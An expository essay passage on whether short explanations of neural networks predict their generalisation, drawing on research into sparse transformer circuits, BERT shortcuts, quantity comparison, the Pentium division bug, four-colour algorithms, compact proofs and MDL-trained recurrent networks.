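Researchers rarely have a theorem that locates a language model's failures, but they can sometimes work out where to look from the steps in the explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers trained on Python code. They forced most of the parameters to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models) so that each part of the network connected to only a few others.

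They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they pruned the network, removing components to find a smaller part that still performs the task. They removed each component by freezing it at its average activation.

One task is to close a list in Python. After `[1, 2, 3` the right continuation is `]`, and after `[[1, 2, 3` it is `]]`, because the list is nested inside another. The circuit for this task has seven nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and four edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. It works in three steps:

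1. **Detect.** The token for an open bracket activates a channel that serves as an open-bracket detector.
2. **Average.** An attention head gives almost equal weight to every token so far, and writes the average value of the detector to another channel. The researchers read this channel as the nesting depth.
3. **Threshold.** A second attention head switches on only if that average is high enough, and this leads the model to output `]]`.

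The weak point is the second step. The correct rule depends on the number of brackets still open, but an attention head that weights all tokens equally computes an average. If the detector has the value 1 at open brackets and 0 elsewhere, then k open brackets among n tokens give k/n, and the circuit outputs `]]` when

k/n > θ

where θ is the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.05. A flat list has one open bracket, so the circuit gets it right when 1/n is at most 0.05, which requires at least 20 tokens. A nested list has two open brackets, so the circuit gets it right only when 2/n is above 0.05, which requires fewer than 40 tokens. A researcher who tested both lists only in contexts of 20 to 39 tokens would find no errors. At 50 tokens, the average for the nested list falls to 0.04 and the circuit incorrectly outputs a single bracket.

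Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit. Since the signal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a long enough list should push it below the threshold. When they tested the whole network, not just the pruned circuit, it failed to output `]]` on long nested lists. The failures tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average.

Understanding the circuit also helped the researchers cause the opposite error. The average includes every earlier open bracket, even those outside the list. When the researchers put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]` instead of `]`.

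Lengthening the list also made dense models of similar capability fail. Almost all of these models' weights are nonzero, so the failure is not specific to training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues predicted this without needing a circuit for the dense models. The shared failure does not prove that dense models compute the same average, because other ways of estimating depth could also weaken as the context grows.

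The length of the explanation did not indicate that the circuit would fail on long lists. "Average the open brackets and apply a threshold" is about as long as "count the unclosed brackets and apply a threshold", but only the first implies errors on long lists. The size of the circuit did not indicate the failure either. Dense and sparse models both failed on long lists, although over all 20 tasks the circuits in dense models were on average about 16 times as large as those in sparse models with the same pretraining loss.

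The count of seven nodes also depends partly on how the researchers drew the circuit. They removed some components by hand that seemed redundant, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that careless rescaling can hide real complexity. Their simplified account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the channels it includes have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

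Freezing components at their average is also a weaker test than replacing their activations with values from other inputs, because freezing removes variation that the model may use. The researchers say they are "reasonably confident" in the explanation for their own distribution of lists. The best evidence for the explanation is that it predicted two unfamiliar errors in the full network, which a small circuit could have failed to do.

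### Word overlap in BERT

A researcher can also shorten an explanation by removing parts of the network until only a small subnetwork remains. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) shows what this can lose in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained BERT further on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

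A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences in a pair share many words. The test set HANS contains pairs for which that shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", though both use exactly the same words. In other pairs, the second sentence is a clause of the first, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is paired with "The actor ran", which does not follow from it. The researchers focused on four types of pair, with 1,000 examples of each.

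The researchers removed attention heads from the trained model by replacing each head's output with its average over the training data. An optimisation procedure chose which heads to keep so that the smaller network's predictions stayed close to the full network's. It could also remove whole layers of neurons, but it never did. The researchers repeated the procedure with 12 random seeds at each level of pruning.

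Every subnetwork with half of the components removed scored within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. On the pairs with "if", it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork got 41.4% of the pairs with swapped subject and object right and 18.0% of the pairs with "if", while another got 19.5% and 50.2%. The subnetworks were the same size and almost equally accurate on MNLI, so a researcher could not have used size or MNLI accuracy to decide which one to trust on which kind of pair.

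With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but lost nearly all of their ability to generalise to HANS. The full model scored 83.3% on MNLI, so an attentive researcher would have had some warning. The subnetworks with half their components are more worrying because they passed the check on familiar data.

It would be natural to conclude that BERT contains a shortcut and a separate general method, and that heavy pruning keeps the shortcut. Bhaskar and colleagues found otherwise. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalise at all. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences, which is what a word-overlap rule would need. But removing these heads from the full model made it worse on HANS:

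| Heads removed from the full model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One of the nine | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine, including that one | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The other heads apparently build on the word-overlap heads and correct for them. The researchers call the nine heads the "heuristic core". A short explanation of this core could be accurate, but it would omit the components that determine how well the network does on HANS.

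The researchers also looked, at different stages of training, for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy was within three points of the full model's. On MNLI, its size stayed about the same throughout. On HANS, and on an even mixture of the two datasets, it grew sharply as the model began to generalise.

The model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences changed a great deal during training, while the size of the smallest faithful subnetwork on familiar sentences hardly changed. A researcher who measured that size only on MNLI could not have distinguished a checkpoint that relied on word overlap from one that had begun to rely on it less. On the wider set of inputs, the checkpoint that generalised better needed a larger subnetwork.

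The evidence comes only from classification tasks. A subnetwork is also not a written procedure, and its number of heads is only a rough proxy for description length. On a second pair of datasets, about whether two questions mean the same thing, the effect was smaller but in the same direction. The main findings also held for two other models of that period, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with more than seven billion parameters may generalise differently.

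### Comparing quantities in different units

A short explanation can also fail on inputs inside the range that researchers test, if those inputs are rare enough. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* gives an example from more recent models. The researchers asked seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". An obvious short explanation of the right answers is that the model converts both quantities to the same unit and compares them.

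The correct rule fits in one line. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two numbers, and let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger exactly when

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0

The left-hand side is the margin. With base-10 logarithms, a margin of 1 means that the first quantity is ten times the second. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

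Accuracy depended strongly on the ratio between the two quantities. When one quantity was between 10 and 100 times the other, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, was right essentially every time. When the quantities differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, its accuracy fell to 79% if the second was larger and 75% if the first was. The same pattern appeared in all seven models, for lengths and weights, and with different wordings of the question.

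A random test would contain few of these hard cases. Suppose a researcher draws both numbers evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10,000 and picks each unit at random from millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres. Fewer than 4% of the pairs would differ by less than a factor of 1.6. The model could fail on these pairs and still score very well overall, so "it converts the units and compares" would look like an excellent explanation.

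To find a better explanation, the researchers fitted simple statistical models to the language model's preferences. They measured preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities that the language model gave to the two answers. They fitted the statistical models on 20,000 comparisons of metric lengths and tested them on another 5,000. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each explanation accounts for, where 1 is all of it.

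| What the explanation uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, which gives the correct answer | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| The exact difference between the numbers and the exact difference between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether each difference exceeds various thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |

The correct rule accounts for much of the model's behaviour over all comparisons, but for almost none of it on close ones. Two crude cues, which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit, still account for about three quarters of the behaviour on close comparisons. In many easy cases, such as 5 km against 3 cm, the cues agree. In a close comparison between different units, the larger number usually comes with the smaller unit, so the cues disagree and coarse versions of them can give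 the wrong answer.

The last three explanations in the table all start from the same two differences. Adding the exact differences gives the correct rule. Keeping only their signs gives a rule that is at least as short but cannot determine whether 110 cm is longer or shorter than 1.2 m. A researcher could easily describe both rules as "it compares the numbers and the units", which would leave out the step that causes the errors.

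Fitting straight lines could understate how well the margin explains close comparisons. A model that always chose correctly might switch its preference abruptly when the margin crosses zero, and a straight line would describe that switch badly. The researchers therefore also tried curves with adjustable steepness and small neural networks. With the curves, the margin became the best explanation over all comparisons but still did poorly on close ones, so the straight lines do not fully explain the crude cues' advantage there.

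The researchers also tested their account by changing the model's activations. They looked for parts of the activations that carried the difference between the numbers or between the units, and replaced them with the corresponding parts from other questions. When they tested every account on the same pairs of questions, the model's answer changed as predicted 89.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% when they looked instead for the two quantities on a common scale. Chance was 50%.

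This is evidence that the model represents the two differences in a form that affects its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model combines them crudely, because the researchers calculated the predicted answers by adding the exact differences. The result for the common scale was also far above chance, so the model may represent converted quantities too.

The researchers' account did better than the alternatives they tried, but they do not claim to have ruled out every other mechanism. They studied single comparisons with short answers, and their statistical models may miss more complicated interactions between cues.

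The results may also not carry over to models that write out their reasoning. The researchers looked at some selected answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model of about the same size. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second. Selected examples can't establish an accuracy rate, but they suggest that "it converts the units and compares" could explain one model's written working well and still be a poor explanation of how a similar model produces a short answer.

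## General algorithms that take a long description

A long explanation can lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who sees hundreds of separate cases may conclude that the network hasn't learned a general algorithm, even when the cases together form one.

### What exceptions cost

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 and gets 128 of the 12,769 input pairs wrong, or about 1%. To describe its outputs exactly, a researcher has to list these errors after the rule. Each error takes log₂ 12,769, or about 13.6 bits, to identify the pair and another 6.8 bits to give the network's answer, so the full list takes about 2,600 bits. The rule itself, `(a + b) % 113`, has 13 characters, or 104 bits, so the errors take about 25 times as much space as the rule.

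Because the order of the exceptions doesn't matter, a better code could identify all 128 pairs in about 1,030 bits instead of 1,750. The exceptions would then take about 1,900 bits in total, still 18 times as many as the rule. A complete table takes 87,000 bits, so the MDL principle would still favour the rule with its exceptions. But a reader who sees a one-line rule followed by 128 special cases could easily take the network for a patchwork.

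The number of bits is not enough to determine whether the exceptions have a common cause. For example, suppose two networks add whole numbers from 0 to 999 and are tested on 12,800 problems, of which only 128 need a carry. The first network carries correctly but makes 128 random errors. The second never carries, so it gets exactly the 128 carry problems wrong. If a researcher describes each network as "it adds" and lists the corrections, the two lists are equally long.

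On new problems drawn evenly from the whole range, the first network should still be right about 99% of the time. The second is right only if no column needs a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 sum to 9 or less, so the chance that none of the three columns needs a carry is 0.55³, or about 17%.

Reading the second network's list would reveal the problem, and adding "without carrying" to the rule would replace all 128 entries. The first network's list has no such pattern. But failing to find a pattern does not prove there is none, and some general algorithms need a long list of cases that nobody knows how to shorten.

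### Division with a table of digits

Intel's Pentium processor, which the company released in 1993, used a lookup table to divide. Its method, called SRT, works like long division in base 4. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes it in a few lines. Take a number p and a divisor d, both at least 1 and less than 2, and start with p₀ = p. Then repeat two steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

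1. Use the leading bits of pₖ and d to look up a digit qₖ, which is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.
2. Compute the next remainder, pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd).

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + …. When the processor divides 1.875 by 1, for example, the digits are 2, −1 and 2, and 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. The negative digit corrects the first, which was slightly too large. Because each digit only has to be roughly right, the processor can choose it from seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. The table therefore has 2¹¹, or 2,048, cells.

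The method gives the right quotient for every p and d as long as the remainder always stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Whenever pₖ is in that range, at least one of the five digits brings pₖ − qₖd within 2d/3 of zero, and multiplying by 4 gives a new remainder in the same range. Edelman shows by induction that after k steps

p/d = q₀ + q₁/4 + … + qₖ₋₁/4ᵏ⁻¹ + (pₖ/d)/4ᵏ

Since pₖ/d is never larger than 8/3 in size, the last term shrinks towards zero and the digits converge on the exact quotient. This proof only requires that every cell the method can reach holds a digit that keeps the remainder in range. It does not check each of the roughly 2¹²⁶ pairs of numbers that the Pentium's internal format allows.

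The first Pentiums did not meet this condition. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope analysis of the chip, found that 16 cells were missing their entries. Eleven of the missing entries had no effect, but the other five cells held 0 instead of 2. When a division reached one of those five, the remainder jumped to about 10d, and no later digit could bring it back into range.

The error occurred in only about one in 9 billion random divisions, so a tester would need more than six billion of them for an even chance of seeing it. Edelman shows that the method can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row at particular positions. He also quotes Pratt, who studied the flaw in detail and warned that engineers won't write a test for a cell they believe is unreachable. In 1994 a mathematician found the flaw by chance while working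 on prime numbers, and Intel eventually replaced the chips.

The chip stores the table as rows of logic, each of which can fill many cells at once. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the correction shortened the table from 112 rows to 74. Intel had filled all the unused cells with 2, which removed a jagged border that took many rows to describe. If Intel had filled in only the missing cells, the border would have stayed jagged, and the table would still have been correct but presumably about as long as before. Both versions would be correct because every reachable cell keeps the remainder in range.

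Engineers can also prove such conditions with a computer's help. *Digit Serial Methods with Applications to Division and Square Root* (Ferguson, Bingham and colleagues, 2017) derives bounds on the digits and errors for a family of division and square-root methods, and verifies them with HOL Light, a program that checks proofs.

The Pentium's table is long for someone who reads the cells off the chip without knowing the formula, because they would have a list of 2,048 entries. A short program based on the formula can generate the same table, and Edelman prints one of about ten lines. Each cell in regular use is used in an enormous number of divisions, unlike a cell of the modulo-113 table.

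### Four-colouring with 633 configurations

Nobody has a comparable formula for the list of cases used to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians replace each region with a point, called a vertex, and connect the vertices of neighbouring regions with lines that don't cross. Adding lines never makes the vertices easier to colour, so it is enough to prove the theorem for graphs whose faces (the areas bounded by the lines) are all triangles.

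Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, gave a proof that also provides a colouring algorithm. It relies on a list of 633 small patterns of vertices, called configurations:

1. Find one of the 633 configurations in the graph.
2. Replace it with something smaller, and colour the resulting graph by the same method.
3. Put the configuration back and colour it, first changing colours elsewhere if necessary.

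If a short cycle in the graph interferes with these steps, the algorithm splits the graph at that cycle and colours the pieces.

The third step can work as follows for a vertex with four neighbours. If the neighbours use only three colours, the vertex gets the fourth. Otherwise, suppose the neighbours have colours 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around the vertex. The algorithm starts at the neighbour with colour 1 and follows every path through vertices of colours 1 and 3. If no path reaches the neighbour with colour 3, the algorithm swaps the two colours on all the vertices it reached, which frees colour 1 for the middle vertex. If a path does reach that neighbour, the path separates the neighbour with colour 2 from the one with colour 4. Swapping colours 2 and 4 in the same way, starting from the neighbour with colour 2, then frees colour 2.

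Two results make the algorithm general. Robertson and colleagues checked by computer that none of the 633 configurations can prevent a four-colouring, and they proved that every graph without a troublesome short cycle contains at least one of these configurations. For the second result, they give each vertex a charge of 10 × (6 − d), where d is its number of neighbours. The charges always add up to 120. A set of 32 rules then moves charge between neighbouring vertices without changing the total, so at least one vertex ends up with a positive charge. A long but finite check shows that one of the 633 configurations always lies close to such a vertex.

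No known formula generates the list. Robertson and colleagues report that the first nine rules for moving charge follow some system, but that they found the rest by trial and error. The algorithm still works for every planar graph, of any size.

Later researchers made the algorithm faster by making the list longer. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 8,202 configurations to prove that every graph contains separate configurations or short cycles in numbers proportional to its size. The algorithm can therefore handle a fixed fraction of the graph at once. *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list and reduces the running time to linear, the best possible.

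| Algorithm | Configurations | Running time for n vertices grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | nearly 1,500 | n⁴ |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1996 | 633 | n² |
| Inoue and colleagues, March 2026 | 8,202 | n log n |
| Inoue and colleagues, October 2026 | 8,202 | n |

The newest algorithm also stores, for each configuration, how many rounds of recolouring each possible colouring of its surroundings may need. Inoue and colleagues call this "a huge constant amount of information".

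A much shorter program could try every possible colouring until it finds a valid one. This is just as general, but a graph with 100 vertices has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible colourings. The long list makes the algorithm fast enough to use. A neural network also has to produce its output in a limited number of steps, so it may be more likely to contain something like the long, fast method than the short, slow one.

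Suppose a network coloured graphs in this way and a researcher had recovered its configurations one by one. The explanation would look like a list of special cases. The researcher could not tell from its length, or from the cases themselves, whether it covered every graph or only the common ones. To show that it covered every graph, the researcher would need an argument like the one about charges.

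### Proofs about 151 small transformers

A proof about a trained network has to deal with its actual weights, which never match a tidy algorithm exactly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 small transformers, each of which has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

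The short explanation of how these networks find the largest number is that the single attention head attends most to that number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 20 and 21 and the others are much smaller, about three quarters of the attention goes to 21.

The researchers checked this explanation against the weights. They split the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives into simple patterns of different strengths. The strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Copying was reliable except for the smallest numbers, which are the largest of the four in only about 0.01% of inputs.

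Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They compared 102 ways of constructing one, which fall into three groups:

- **Brute force.** The program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.
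- **Cubic.** The program checks only simplified inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. The work therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values, 64³, and not with 64⁴.
- **Sub-cubic.** The program avoids going through all combinations of three numbers. It treats numbers well below the largest as a group, for example, and assumes that the most harmful of them is present.

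The table gives average results for the 151 networks, with costs rounded to the nearest power of two. The "direct path" is the route by which the last number can affect the output without going through the attention head.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
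| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up separate effects | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on the direct path | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. It also works when brute force is infeasible. For networks trained to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

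The proofs that take the least computation guarantee much less, and the last one in the table guarantees right answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The networks, and therefore their accuracy, are the same in every row. The guarantee is weak because each simplification leaves out small, irregular parts of the weights, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most harmful way possible. A hundred unrelated errors of size 1, each as likely to be positive as negative, usually add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 if it uses no information about the errors beyond their size.

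Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention matrix, which is a product of four smaller matrices. The error was small when they simplified the product, but when they simplified each of the four matrices first, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

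ARC, which supported the work, doubts that proofs of this kind can work for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between the parts of a network, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC prefers to assume there is no structure until someone points it out. For the same small transformers, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but the estimates, unlike the proven bounds, are not guaranteed to hold.

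Of the examples here, these transformers are the closest to what a researcher is likely to face. Their main method can be described in one sentence and gives the right answer on every input. A complete description of the weights would still be long, because the irregular details this method leaves out would take a great many bits to describe, but much of that detail hardly affects the answers. For example, when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy was 99.93%, essentially the same as before.

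### Proof length and description length

A proof is short in this sense if a computer can check it quickly, even if it takes many pages to write down. The instruction "run the network on every input and count the right answers" fits on one line but takes 2⁴⁷ operations to carry out. The sub-cubic proofs take only about 2²¹ operations but need pages of mathematics to justify them. Gross and colleagues don't count this mathematics toward a proof's length because it is much shorter than the list of the network's parameters.

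The count of unexplained dimensions is closer to description length. It is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the structure that the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴. Proofs that took fewer operations generally left fewer values unexplained, so the two measures are related. But this count doesn't include the bits needed to write each value or to state the assumed structure.

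Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's simplicity by the compactness of a proof and its accuracy by the tightness of the proof's guarantee, and note that there is a trade-off between the two. Unlike the two terms of the two-part code, these measures have no common unit, so there is no natural way to weigh a million operations against one percentage point of guaranteed accuracy.

### Proofs for other tasks

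Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Their explanation describes an idealised network that treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so checking one pair checks them all. They then proved a limit on how far the real network can differ from the ideal one.

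This took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but 0% for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit the explanation. For the 55 where they found no mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%. They caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

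In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the main layer of neurons, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers, and they confirmed their results on another 150 transformers.

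They also found a reason to make the explanation longer. In these networks, the score that a frequency gives to a candidate answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the frequency written as an angle. The second factor has the same form as the modulo-113 network's score. But for some pairs the first factor is close to zero, and the frequency then contributes almost nothing. The networks compensate with extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. An explanation that left these out would be shorter, but it would not show how the network deals with the pairs on which its main method is weak.

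Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of a few shared features. The experiments used small language models that write children's stories. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but uninformative for a whole model. One reason is that each layer multiplies the previous layer's error bound by a constant and adds a new error. If the constant were 2, an error in the first layer could be 16 times as large four layers later.

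*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed on one input and certifies that it holds for all inputs within a fixed distance of that input. The method works on pretrained transformers, but the guarantee does not cover the rest of the target domain.

### Whether length is a sign of imperfect learning

It is reasonable to treat a long description as a warning, because a network that had learned an algorithm perfectly would need no corrections to its outputs, and each correction is for a failure. Wu and colleagues also found evidence for this view inside their networks. They assumed in their explanation that one quantity was constant, but it varied in some networks, so describing those networks would take more numbers. The same networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

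This argument is strongest when the extra bits describe wrong answers. The 128 errors in the modulo-113 example show that the network has not learned addition perfectly, and by a strict definition it does not run a general algorithm on all 12,769 pairs. But we can already see that from its 99% accuracy, without measuring a description. It would also be misleading to call the network a collection of cases if one method produces the other 12,641 answers.

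The argument is much weaker when the extra bits describe how the network gets right answers. The additional frequencies in Yip and colleagues' networks make the method work on more pairs. In BERT, the smallest subnetwork that matched the full model on unfamiliar sentences grew as the model learned to generalise. A researcher who took a long description as a sign of poor learning would have been wrong in both cases.

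A description can also be long because researchers haven't yet found a better one. When Wu and colleagues turned an earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a proof, the proof guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network they tried. Their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for many of those networks. The best explanation available sets only an upper limit on how long a description has to be, and a later researcher may find a shorter one for the same network.

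## Evidence that choosing the shorter network improves generalisation

The case for shortness is strongest when researchers use it to choose the network itself. Several groups have trained small networks to minimise description length, and some of these networks provably run general algorithms. In other cases, the shorter network was worse because it left out something rare.

### Scoring a network in bits

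Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks in this way. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and some of its connections carry values from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. The network's MDL score is the length of a two-part code: the bits needed to write down the network, plus the bits needed to write down the training data with the network's help.

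The description of a network lists its units and connections. Each unit has an activation function, which turns its total input into an output. Describing this function takes 0 bits if it passes the input on unchanged, 2 bits if it squares the input, 4 if it rounds the input down, and 8 if it is a step from 0 to 1. Describing each connection takes enough bits to name the unit it leads to, one bit to show whether it carries its value to the next time step, and the bits for its weight.

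Each weight is encoded as a fraction with a sign. A whole number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits, because d ones and a zero mark its length before the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 13 bits, with 5 for the 2, 7 for the 5 and 1 for the sign. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which also takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234 is smaller, but it takes 57 bits because its fraction is 1,117/50,000.

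The number of bits needed to encode the data depends on the probabilities the network assigns to each symbol. A symbol with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits. If a symbol appears that the network gave probability zero, the number of bits is infinite.

A tiny change to a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, so gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot minimise this score. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It kept a population of 125,000 networks, copied the better ones with small random changes, such as a new unit or a different weight, and discarded the worse ones.

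### Networks that are right at every length

One of their tasks was to predict each next symbol in strings from the language aⁿbⁿ, which have equal numbers of a's and b's, such as aaabbb. The network cannot predict with certainty when the a's will stop, but the first b determines the rest of the string, including where it ends.

The researchers also repeated the search with other objectives. The table gives the loss in bits per symbol, and the best possible test loss is 0.258.

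| What the search minimised | Training cost | Test cost | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network bits only | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Data bits only | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Data bits and the sizes of the weights (L1) | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| Data bits and the squares of the weights (L2) | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Data bits and network bits (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

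L1 and L2 are standard penalties that discourage large weights. The networks trained with either penalty, or with none, fitted the training strings slightly better than the MDL network because they picked up accidental patterns. Only the MDL network reached the best possible loss on new strings.

A similar MDL network, trained on 500 strings with at most 22 a's, is small enough to understand completely. Its single hidden unit goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. When it returns to 0, the network predicts the end of the string. Lan and colleagues wrote a formula in n for the value of every unit at each stage of a string. This let them prove, as no finite test could, that the network gives the right probabilities for every n, to within one part in a million.

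They proved similar results for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, and for the addition of binary numbers. The addition network reads both numbers from the right, one digit at a time. One unit adds the two digits and the carry. A second unit halves this sum and rounds down, which gives the next carry, and the output unit subtracts twice that carry from the sum. The network learned this from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, and it is correct for every pair of whole numbers. The best conventional recurrent network reached 79.4% on new pairs, even though the researchers chose it from 84 configurations by its test results.

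These networks are the best evidence for inferring that a short network is general. Their training data contained no very long strings. But a counter that works at every length is shorter to write down than one that stops working at length 23, so a search that favours shorter networks favours the general counter.

The method did not always succeed. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the researchers ran the search three times on 500 strings, and the network with the best training score was 97.6% accurate on the predictable symbols of new strings. Another run produced a network that was perfectly accurate but had a worse training score. The researchers acknowledge that MDL is "not immune to overfitting".

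The network for Dyck-1, the language of correctly matched brackets, has a subtler fault. It never closes a bracket that isn't open, and never ends a string while a bracket is still open. But the true probability of opening another bracket is always 0.3, while the network's estimate falls from a third when one bracket is open to a ninth when ten are. Such deep nesting is rare, so the error has little effect on the network's predictions overall.

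In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) later restricted the search to standard activation functions. An MDL network trained on only 100 strings from aⁿbⁿ made no mistakes up to n = 35,000, where the researchers stopped because the test was taking too long. MDL training failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and on Dyck-2, which has two kinds of bracket. The researchers suspect that the search missed the best networks.

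### Why small weights are not the same as short descriptions

Conventional training often penalises large weights in the hope of getting simpler networks. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested whether this helps a network learn aⁿbⁿ. They took an LSTM, a common recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, and set its weights by hand so that it counts correctly for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings.

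The best trained network learned from strings up to n = 21, and the researchers selected it using strings from n = 22 to 71. It gave correct answers up to n = 72. At n = 73, just beyond the selection range, it began to accept strings with one b too few because its count drifted slightly.

The hand-built network needs large weights to keep its count exact, and many of them are multiples of 127. L1 and L2 penalise these large weights heavily. The fractional code, however, uses only 19 bits for 127 and 41 bits for a typical trained weight such as 0.387. With a weak L1 penalty, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was 250, compared with 16.7 near the trained one. The MDL score favoured the hand-built network, at 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one.

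Lan and colleagues also changed the hand-built network's weights along two random directions and calculated the score at each point. The correct network had the lowest score in this region under MDL, but under L1 and L2 the lowest score went to a different network that made mistakes. This is good evidence that the standard penalties can lead training away from a correct solution. It is weaker evidence for MDL, because almost any small random change turns a round weight into a long fraction, which MDL penalises. Lan and colleagues note that a network elsewhere could have a better MDL score and still perform worse.

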